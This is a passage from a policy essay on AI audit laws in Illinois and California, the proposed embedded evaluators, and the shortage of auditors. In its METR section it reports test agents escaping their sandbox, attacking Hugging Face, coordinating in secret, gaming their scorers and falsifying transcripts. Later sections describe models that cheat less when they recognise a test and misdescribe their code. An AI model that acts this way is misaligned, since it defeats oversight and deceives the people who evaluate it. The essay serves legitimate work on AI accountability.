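|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements | SB 813 takes effect |
| January 1, 2028 | Audit duty begins | Rules for designating IVOs are due |
| January 1, 2029 | State's first report on its Act is due | Registry is due, and unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits |

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and saw California's laws as a sign of more to come. Given these dates, auditors will spend 2027 preparing.

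Throughout 2028, an auditor could examine a frontier developer under Illinois law even if no public body had checked the auditor's competence. Auditors will have to choose their own standards and criteria in the meantime, and AB 1405 is a reasonable template for the parts that Illinois left open. An auditor can adopt its ban on self-review, its 12-month rule for former employees and its disclosure of gaps in access before any law requires them. If the Government Operations Agency publishes its IVO criteria on time, developers could use them to compare auditors.

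California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for ten years, which will be awkward in Illinois, where developers can forbid auditors to copy materials or take notes. To meet both sets of rules, an auditor should settle this in the contract, perhaps by having the developer preserve a sealed copy of the evidence.

From 2029, auditors may also need to register in California to do audits there that Illinois requires. A developer will probably use one framework for both states, so an auditor who tests its controls for Illinois is also testing controls that SB 53 requires, which arguably makes the work a covered audit. AB 1405 provides that it won't impede or delay audits required by other laws that come into operation before its own effective dates, but it has more than one such date and doesn't specify whether other states' laws count. Registering would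 be safer, but the agency starts issuing registration numbers on the day the ban begins, so an auditor in the middle of a job could be briefly unable to comply.

### Seven people and many standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version of SB 813 partly because of the proposed commission. It argued that the commission's seven members could not have enough expertise to oversee audit standards for every field that uses AI, including healthcare, finance, transport and education. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. Even JTC 21, the much larger European committee on AI standards, missed its deadline, which supports the Chamber's argument.

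The Assembly committee suggested giving the commission more staff or having specialist working groups draft the standards. McNerney accepted several changes, some in response to other groups. The Legislature's leaders would each appoint one member, an accountant with experience of AI assurance would sit on the commission in place of the head of the accountancy board, and the commission would have to consult outside experts and follow existing standards where practicable. The August amendments then removed the commission from the bill.

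The amendments met the Chamber's objection by dropping most of the task. The Government Operations Agency doesn't have to write standards, but it must decide whether an applicant's methods are good enough, and applicants could specialise in anything from medical software to frontier models. Doing this well will take much of the same expertise as writing standards. The amendments also have a drawback for auditors, who lack agreed criteria for frontier safety. The commission might eventually have written some, but the agency has no duty to.

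The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the audit firm EY, still opposed the bill the day after the amendments. In a letter to the senator, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the group warned that California could drift from international standards because the agency only has to align its criteria with them "to the extent practicable". TechNet, another trade association, pointed to a separate IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. If each state sets its own conditions, audit firms will need several approvals and developers may have to pay for overlapping audits.

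Fragmentation is a risk with so few auditors, because every duplicate audit takes up people who could be doing a new one. SB 813 reduces this risk a little by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. But international standards won't always fit a safety law, as the European Commission found when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act.

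The Alliance also complained that SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have a minimum level of experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. It is right that this leaves a lot to the agency, but strictly requiring a record of similar audits would exclude almost everyone, because hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer. The Alliance would rather have legislators decide where outside verification is needed before creating official verifiers, and rely meanwhile on companies' own impact assessments and risk management. Those are first-party checks, so they can't give a regulator independent evidence. Illinois has already decided that frontier developers need outside verification, and its audits would go ahead with or without approved auditors.

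The Alliance's point about lawsuits is stronger. A court may consider an audit done under a standard "identified" through SB 813, but the law doesn't explain how the agency formally identifies one. Developers may buy audits as legal protection without knowing whether a court will consider them.

### A federal licence and two audits a year

A federal law could replace this patchwork. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee, the draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, set their qualifications and standards of practice, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials and access to staff.

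The draft would therefore combine California's supervision of auditors with Illinois's requirement that developers hire one, and would go further than either state. The Center would receive the audit results and could refer a developer to the Attorney General, while Illinois may see only a redacted report. The IVO would also assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, so it could object to a weak framework that would pass an audit in Illinois.

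To do that consistently, IVOs would need an agreed minimum. The Center would develop guidelines and voluntary standards, which would take time. Until then, IVOs would be left to set their own thresholds, which auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act mostly avoided doing. Two audits a year would also double the number of jobs for the same small group of specialists. If licensing went slowly, developers could face a shortage like the one that followed the EU's stricter rules for medical device certifiers.

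None of this is imminent, since nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). As written, the draft would, for three years after enactment, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That could override Illinois's audit requirement and parts of any stronger Californian law. California's registry might survive, since it regulates auditors rather than developers, but a court would probably have to decide.

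### Evaluators inside the developer

Even two audits a year would mostly review decisions a developer has already made. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. If engineers cut a biological-weapons test short to meet a release date, an annual auditor might find this in the test logs months later, but an embedded evaluator could notice it that week and raise it before customers get the model.

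Anthropic had called for something close to this. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that qualified third parties should have to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. This went well beyond Anthropic's position in 2024, when it expected testing to become a legal requirement but wanted to try out the system first.

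Alongside the essay, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, Anthropic published a policy framework that is more specific about the evaluators. Each developer would regularly engage at least one evaluator and give it access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review of that report, including any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the risk. The developer generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information. Anthropic has an interest in these rules because it would be subject to them, but they would expose it to public criticism it can now avoid.

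The idea of embedding evaluators had gained wider support by the autumn. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. That month Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

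*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Several of its thirteen authors work for, or have since joined, evaluators, developers or the state, which suggests the field is small.

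On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Legislators may change the bill as heavily as they changed SB 813. It would have the state assign embedded evaluators to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). AB 1 could therefore cover a well-funded lab with little revenue, which Illinois's revenue-based threshold could miss. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill in *RTFB* but expects its technical problems to need fixing. He notes that it also lowers the size threshold for models from 10^26 computing operations to 10^25.

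Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The California Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Embedded evaluators would make this power more useful, because officials can't stop a dangerous training run they don't know about. Bauer-Kahan's office points out that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from companies that chose to report them.

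### What state assignment would solve

The main worry about evaluators who work inside a developer is capture, where they come to serve the company they are supposed to check. A developer in Illinois will be able to replace a strict auditor, as X did under the Digital Services Act. The strongest argument for AB 1's approach is that if the state assigns the evaluators, a developer can't pick a lenient one or quietly drop a strict one.

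Assignment does less to prevent capture from other sources. Evaluators may still hesitate to offend a developer that pays them directly. Paying them from a common fund, financed by a levy on all large developers, would weaken that financial tie, and Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding for the same reason. Evaluators who spend years working beside a developer's engineers may also adopt their assumptions or hope to join them. The state could rotate evaluators between companies and make them wait before taking a job at one they have assessed, a rule that California considered for auditors but left out of AB 1405. The drawback of rotation is that new evaluators need time to learn how a company's systems work.

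Developers can also make an evaluation less useful by redacting it. They have good reasons to keep some findings secret, since details of how a model failed a biological-weapons test could help someone exploit the failure. But a developer that controls the redactions can also remove embarrassing findings, and readers can't tell which kind is missing. A state-assigned evaluator who reports directly to officials solves this problem for the government, but the public would still depend on whatever the developer or the state chose to release. Anthropic's framework would serve the public better, because the evaluator would tell them whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.

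Embedded evaluators also wouldn't replace auditors. They could warn officials that a test was inadequate without reaching a signed conclusion on whether the developer complied with the law throughout the year. An auditor could use the evaluators' records as evidence, but the same people shouldn't do both jobs, because they would be judging safety tests they had helped to shape.

California would therefore need two groups of specialists, and the state would have to find one of them itself because it would assign those specialists to developers. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect at the start of 2028. By then, the criteria for IVOs will have only just come due, and the registry may still be a year away. If there were too few qualified evaluators, the state would have to leave some developers without one, assign the same evaluators to competitors who worry about their secrets, or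 recruit evaluators from the developers themselves.

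## What outside evaluators of frontier models can verify today

METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI shows in unusual detail how much outsiders can check inside a frontier developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and on July 29 the two agreed on the terms of an independent investigation.

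METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on work at OpenAI by two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days in all. METR's policy is not to take payment from developers for such assessments, but it accepts free use of their models and used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's.

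OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. METR agreed to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

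METR had no rule to check OpenAI against, so it investigated what the agents did rather than auditing whether OpenAI had met its obligations. The investigation is still a good guide to what an auditor could verify, because an auditor would need much the same records, interviews and methods.

In a letter to OpenAI that September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms, provided data on only a single week and limited other access. METR's account partly supports this. OpenAI set the dates, and although the agreed period was 18 days, nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from the last seven days. But most of the questions followed METR's own list, and OpenAI twice gave the investigators more data than it had first selected.

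### What METR found and how it checked

METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted means and were looking for ways to fool the software that scored them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though METR found only small-scale tests of this. This is awkward for auditors, who would use this kind of record to check the agents.

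The investigators' main sources were the messages and about 1,300 transcripts showing each agent's actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on OpenAI to provide the data they asked for.

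At first, OpenAI chose which transcripts METR saw, using search terms linked to the attack on Hugging Face. METR had about 285 by the end of the first visit. To find out how much was missing, it later randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

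OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, and METR tested it with another 100 messages. This time, the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. METR could read a little over 90 percent of that activity because parts of many transcripts were missing. Financial auditors use a similar technique when they pick deliveries from a warehouse log and look for the matching invoices. The technique can expose a selective set of records even when the auditor has no reason to suspect the client.

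However, METR got the larger set only because OpenAI chose to provide it. On August 3, METR had asked for broader data but offered to publish with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because assembling the rest would take too long. If OpenAI hadn't later changed its mind, the published findings would have been based on about 30 percent of the activity.

METR could not verify everything. OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out. Some agents also communicated through channels that the copy didn't capture. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report on the incident, which METR hadn't seen before publication.

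OpenAI also had considerable control over what METR published. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated at the start of its report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement gives readers some protection against selective redaction, and legislators could easily require the same of auditors.

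METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its main conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being shut out, but might still worry about losing the client.

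### Using AI to investigate AI

Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million words or word fragments long. That was too much for them to read, so they left most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation had run on the same model.

The analysis agents made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change as routine diagnostics, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second analysis agent review the case,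 it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

METR found no specific case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed. It thinks a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but points out that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

Auditors will probably have to accept this trade-off for large incidents, but they can reduce the risk. They can estimate how often the AI is wrong by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves and comparing conclusions. Using another developer's model would also remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI probably wouldn't send its agents' private reasoning to a competitor, but it could let auditors run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on OpenAI's computers.

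### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. Higher levels require more time and access, and leave the developer fewer ways to mislead the auditor. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
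|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its reasoning and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
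| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the developer's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week test found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that this work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns some of the developer's tests, compares written policies with what staff do, and checks that the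 model it tested is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the two higher levels infeasible when they wrote. An AAL-3 auditor would have to account for a developer's computing power well enough to rule out a large secret training run, which remains technically difficult. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has been used for, and ways to detect tampering with it. In setting dates for both levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026.

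METR didn't assign its investigation a level, and the scale fits imperfectly because METR studied an incident rather than a developer's overall safety. Any grade is therefore a judgement, but AAL-1 seems the fairest. The work took weeks, covered a small part of the company and relied on OpenAI to find the data. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which puts the work below AAL-1 in that respect. But they read unredacted records of the agents' reasoning and tested for themselves whether those records were complete, which is closer to AAL-2. They had six days of deep access to one set of records, which can reveal a lot about those records but very little about the rest of the company.

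An Illinois auditor would often need something closer to AAL-2. If a developer promised to finish its biological-weapons tests before each release, an AAL-1 auditor could read the policy and ask staff whether they had followed it, but would need AAL-2 to compare the logs and find a release that went ahead too early.

### Why test results are weak evidence

Most outside evaluators test models and don't investigate incidents. A test can give strong evidence that a model is dangerous, for example if the model writes working malware. If the model doesn't write any, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right way to bring it out. Audits of safety rules often depend on negative results like this, because the developer wants to show that a danger is absent.

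An auditor may get a clear result and still be unable to tell whether the developer passed. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who complete a laboratory task from 10 to 15 percent. No accepted threshold exists for how much help is too much, so the auditor can only compare the result with the developer's own limit.

The score also depends on how evaluators prompt the model, what tools they give it and how many attempts they allow. Anthropic acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that its models' failure rates may differ partly because it did not find the setup most likely to make each one fail. An auditor who tested one model for two days and another for two weeks could easily mistake the effect of the extra testing for a difference in safety.

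Some tests are too large for outsiders to run. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes worst-case experiments that needed infrastructure and expertise rarely found outside major AI labs. OpenAI had outside assessors review its methods and evidence instead, and addressed the gaps they found. Such a review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the assessors still depend on the developer to report the results honestly.

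The timing of a test also limits what it can catch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if developers agreed. But the paper is right about the timing, since most of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

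### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. In November 2026, a researcher writing as peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 percent.

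This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. But if the effect holds more widely, an evaluator who made it obvious that it was running a test would see about a fifth of the cheating. The cheating could also be hard to catch. The model misdescribed what its own code did in several answers, so until closer inspection they looked honest and the grading software looked wrong.

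Anthropic has looked for such effects inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

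An auditor could at least estimate how much test awareness might matter. Suppose a model fails 2 percent of tests, and test awareness affects its choices in 43 percent of them. If it never fails in those cases, all its failures come from the other 57 percent, where the failure rate is 2 ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5 percent. The error would be serious if the limit were 3 percent, because the model would wrongly pass, but it wouldn't change the result if the limit were 10 percent. The estimate assumes that the two groups of tests are otherwise similar and that the auditor can tell them apart.

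*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, however, describes experiments in which inserting or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning made very little difference to its answers. The experiments used eight open-weight models and four benchmarks, covering safety, alignment, moral reasoning and political opinion. This is reassuring about awareness that a model states openly, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that the model never mentions.

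### Models that recognise the user

A model may also respond differently depending on who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), published with the evaluator Transluce, measured this by giving Claude 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude received the user's email address and a short note with their name and background, much as it might in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

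For each identity, the researchers gave Claude 100 items in each version of four tasks: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chances of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to requests that might be harmful. None of the tasks was directly related to the user's identity.

The average effects were small but statistically significant. Confidence estimates were lower for well-known AI people than for ordinary users, by 1.4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 1.5 on the hard problems. Claude's grades were also 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. It refused borderline requests from both groups about equally often.

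A few identities had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in the dilemmas fell 5 points. Compared with its treatment of ordinary users, it was suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. When the user appeared to be the AI critic Emily Bender, suspicion rose 14 points and substantive help fell 13. Askell had the largest overall effects of all 280 identities, along with Greenblatt, an investigator of the Hugging Face incident.

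The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. In a narrower comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence in the dilemmas when the user appeared to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. But in a full repeat on GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a single list of names to avoid.

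Outside evaluators can't rely on reading the model's reasoning either. In the main experiment, Claude's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1 percent of trials. In the wider comparison, older models mentioned it more often, but the latest GPT and Claude models hardly ever did, even though their behaviour still changed.

This matters for an auditor who tests a model's safeguards under their own name. If a developer promised to block 99 percent of dangerous requests, a shift of 8 percentage points would be far larger than the 1 percent that may get through. The effect on clearly dangerous requests may be smaller, because the study used only borderline ones. The effect doesn't cast doubt on METR's findings about Hugging Face, which came from records of what the agents had already done.

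Auditors can run the same test under several ordinary user identities and compare the results. They should also try some real, prominent identities. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests using only made-up people and companies may miss how a model treats the people and companies with power over it.

### Too few evaluators

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to better audits, because finding people to do them is much harder. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold about 0.2 percent of its revenue.

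METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, said METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but couldn't find enough suitable people. As a non-profit, METR can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing developer can be worth more than the salary.

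An audit needs several kinds of specialist. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, argues that an audit team must have the same kinds of expertise as the team that developed the system. If a developer has separate experts in training, security, biological risks and monitoring, an auditor without a counterpart for one of them has to accept that expert's explanations. The audit team doesn't have to be as large, because checking a test takes less work than inventing it. Accounting firms can supply people to examine approvals and internal controls, but not most of the other specialists.

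Demand for audits could quickly exceed supply. As a rough calculation, suppose ten developers each need an AAL-2 audit, and each audit occupies seven specialists for six months. The audits would take 35 person-years, equal to a year's work by METR's entire staff, including those who don't evaluate models. METR would also have to give up its research and turn down all other requests for help, which have come from governments, companies and religious groups.

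Demand for outside evaluation is already rising without a legal mandate. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators despite doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but found that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

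Stronger laws would require even more people. Massachusetts is considering a proposal that would give independent verification organisations advance access to models and the power to question developers. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) found that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system. Training them may take longer than many supporters realise.

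The shortage also makes independence harder to enforce, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or may want to. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written its own independence rules, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises these rules for overlooking recent employment at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a developer to secure future access.

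These gaps in the rules don't prove that any evaluation was biased, but METR's account of how it drafted its report supports the concern about future access. Starting in 2029, California's registration law will close some of the gaps, including those on recent employment and pending job offers. Stricter limits would make auditors more independent but exclude more of the few people who can do the work.

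### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a well-staffed auditor depends on the developer's employees. METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data, and their answers helped METR find what was missing.

On October 9, 2026, six weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

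Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

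OpenAI denied this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't publicly explain what the researchers had disclosed or which policy they had broken, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might share something useful with an evaluator in a way that breaks a confidentiality rule.

The dismissals could make auditors' work harder whichever account is correct. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about them had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know which answers could get them fired has good reason to say as little as possible to an auditor, or to refer every question to a lawyer. The auditor would still receive the documents, but might never hear that a test was rushed or a dataset was incomplete.

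Developers need to protect some information, and those that can't control leaks will share less. But a developer can set clear limits before the audit begins. It could give staff written permission to answer the auditor's questions, list the few subjects that need approval first, and let staff speak without a manager present. It could also be required to notify the regulator and give its reasons before disciplining anyone for what they told the auditor.

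Illinois gives auditors a right to materials, while the EU's rules for auditing online platforms also expressly require access to staff. Illinois protects whistleblowers, but those protections may not cover an employee who answers an auditor's routine question. Until the law is clearer, auditors can put these protections in their contracts and list in their reports any interviews the developer refused or restricted.

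## Whether to require audits before the auditors exist

Illinois's audit requirement starts in January 2028, and specialist evaluators already have more work than they can take on. Few people dispute the shortage. The debate is about what should come first: a mandate that gives people a reason to enter the field, standards and credentials for auditors, or checks that the government conducts or pays for.

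### The dispute over sequence

Supporters of an early mandate argue that a profession forms once somebody has to pay for its services. Malackowski and Malackowski write that Illinois's law describes a profession that doesn't exist, but they don't see this as a flaw. They think technologies such as electricity went through the same stage, and that Illinois has in effect called for a profession with its own methods, accreditation and peer review. The Transparency Coalition predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will work much like financial accounting firms.

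In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It would still give large developers only six months after a law is enacted to start engaging a qualified outside evaluator. Until evaluators are more experienced, developers would keep testing their own models, and the evaluator would give a second opinion on the results.

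This argument depends partly on how much harm waiting could do. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious risks if they act too late. Krywko (2026) reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Waiting for settled methods could therefore take a very long time.

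Trade associations want standards and credentials to exist before audits are required. In the letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, four of them called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked the resources for such complex audits. NetChoice (2026), which represents internet companies, told Illinois legislators that their bill created an "impossible compliance burden". It argued that developers would risk penalties of up to $3 million with no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods to rely on. An auditor can already check whether a developer finished a promised test before a release, so "impossible" is too strong, but the objection holds for vaguer promises.

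Bad audits can also give false comfort, because people who see a signed report may stop asking questions. CDT shares some of this worry and warns that a poorly built auditing system could overlook the most consequential risks.

The case for waiting also suits companies that would rather avoid audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's legislature passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but the final law left it out after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. TechNet signed the letter asking for clear standards, then opposed the bill to create a California commission to write them. It preferred to follow national and international standards, which is a consistent position but means waiting for others to finish them.

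Others want the government to do the checking. Anthropic thinks a public agency should ideally be able to evaluate models and developers' safeguards itself, and could eventually replace private evaluators. A public evaluator wouldn't depend on developers for contracts. The government could also pay private evaluators or assign them to developers, as California's AB 1 would. The usual objection is that governments can't hire enough specialists, and the small size of the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, which has 36 people, gives this some support.

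### Accountants before and after the Securities Acts

Most of the auditing profession already existed when the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 made audits compulsory for companies listed on American stock exchanges, though Malackowski and Malackowski say the acts built a profession around those companies.

Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, studied the archived annual reports of 1,528 companies. Fewer than 30 percent of public companies hired auditors in 1900, but about 80 percent did by 1933. The Securities Exchange Act's audit mandate then raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Before the mandate, companies had also tended to choose auditors with many other clients and experience in their industry. Some of this demand wasn't entirely voluntary, because the New York Stock Exchange had been asking newly listing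 companies to commit to annual audits since April 1932.

Congress considered using government auditors. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) describes how Colonel Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of certified public accountants, helped change the Senate committee's mind. Carter told the senators that the country had about 15,000 certified accountants and that 85 percent of companies on the New York exchange already had independent audits. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress gave the work to private accountants and decided against licensing them federally.

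According to the SEC Historical Society (2012), Carter insisted that public accountants were better equipped for the work than the average government agency. But his profession stood to gain from that answer, and federal examiners had been inspecting railway companies since 1906. Wiesen found that the senators knew little about what auditors did. Johnson found that legislators today were similarly still learning what AI evaluators do while calling for mandatory audits.

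Accountants had textbooks and a growing body of practice in 1933, but few binding rules. One of the first commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Acts, later recalled that even defining "audit" had been hard. Auditors didn't have to inspect a client's stock or ask its customers to confirm what they owed until 1939, after a huge fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins came to light in 1938. Credentials took longer to standardize. The SEC Historical Society's *The Accounting Profession* reports that three state boards accepted a uniform exam for accountants in 1917, but that not every state used it until 1952.

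In American accounting, demand for audits came first, and the profession grew with it for at least three decades before Congress made audits mandatory. Basic procedures were settled about five years after the mandate, and a public supervisor was created seventy years after it. Congress didn't wait for complete standards, which counts against the order the trade associations prefer. But it could rely on 15,000 accountants, and supporters of an AI mandate have no comparable workforce.

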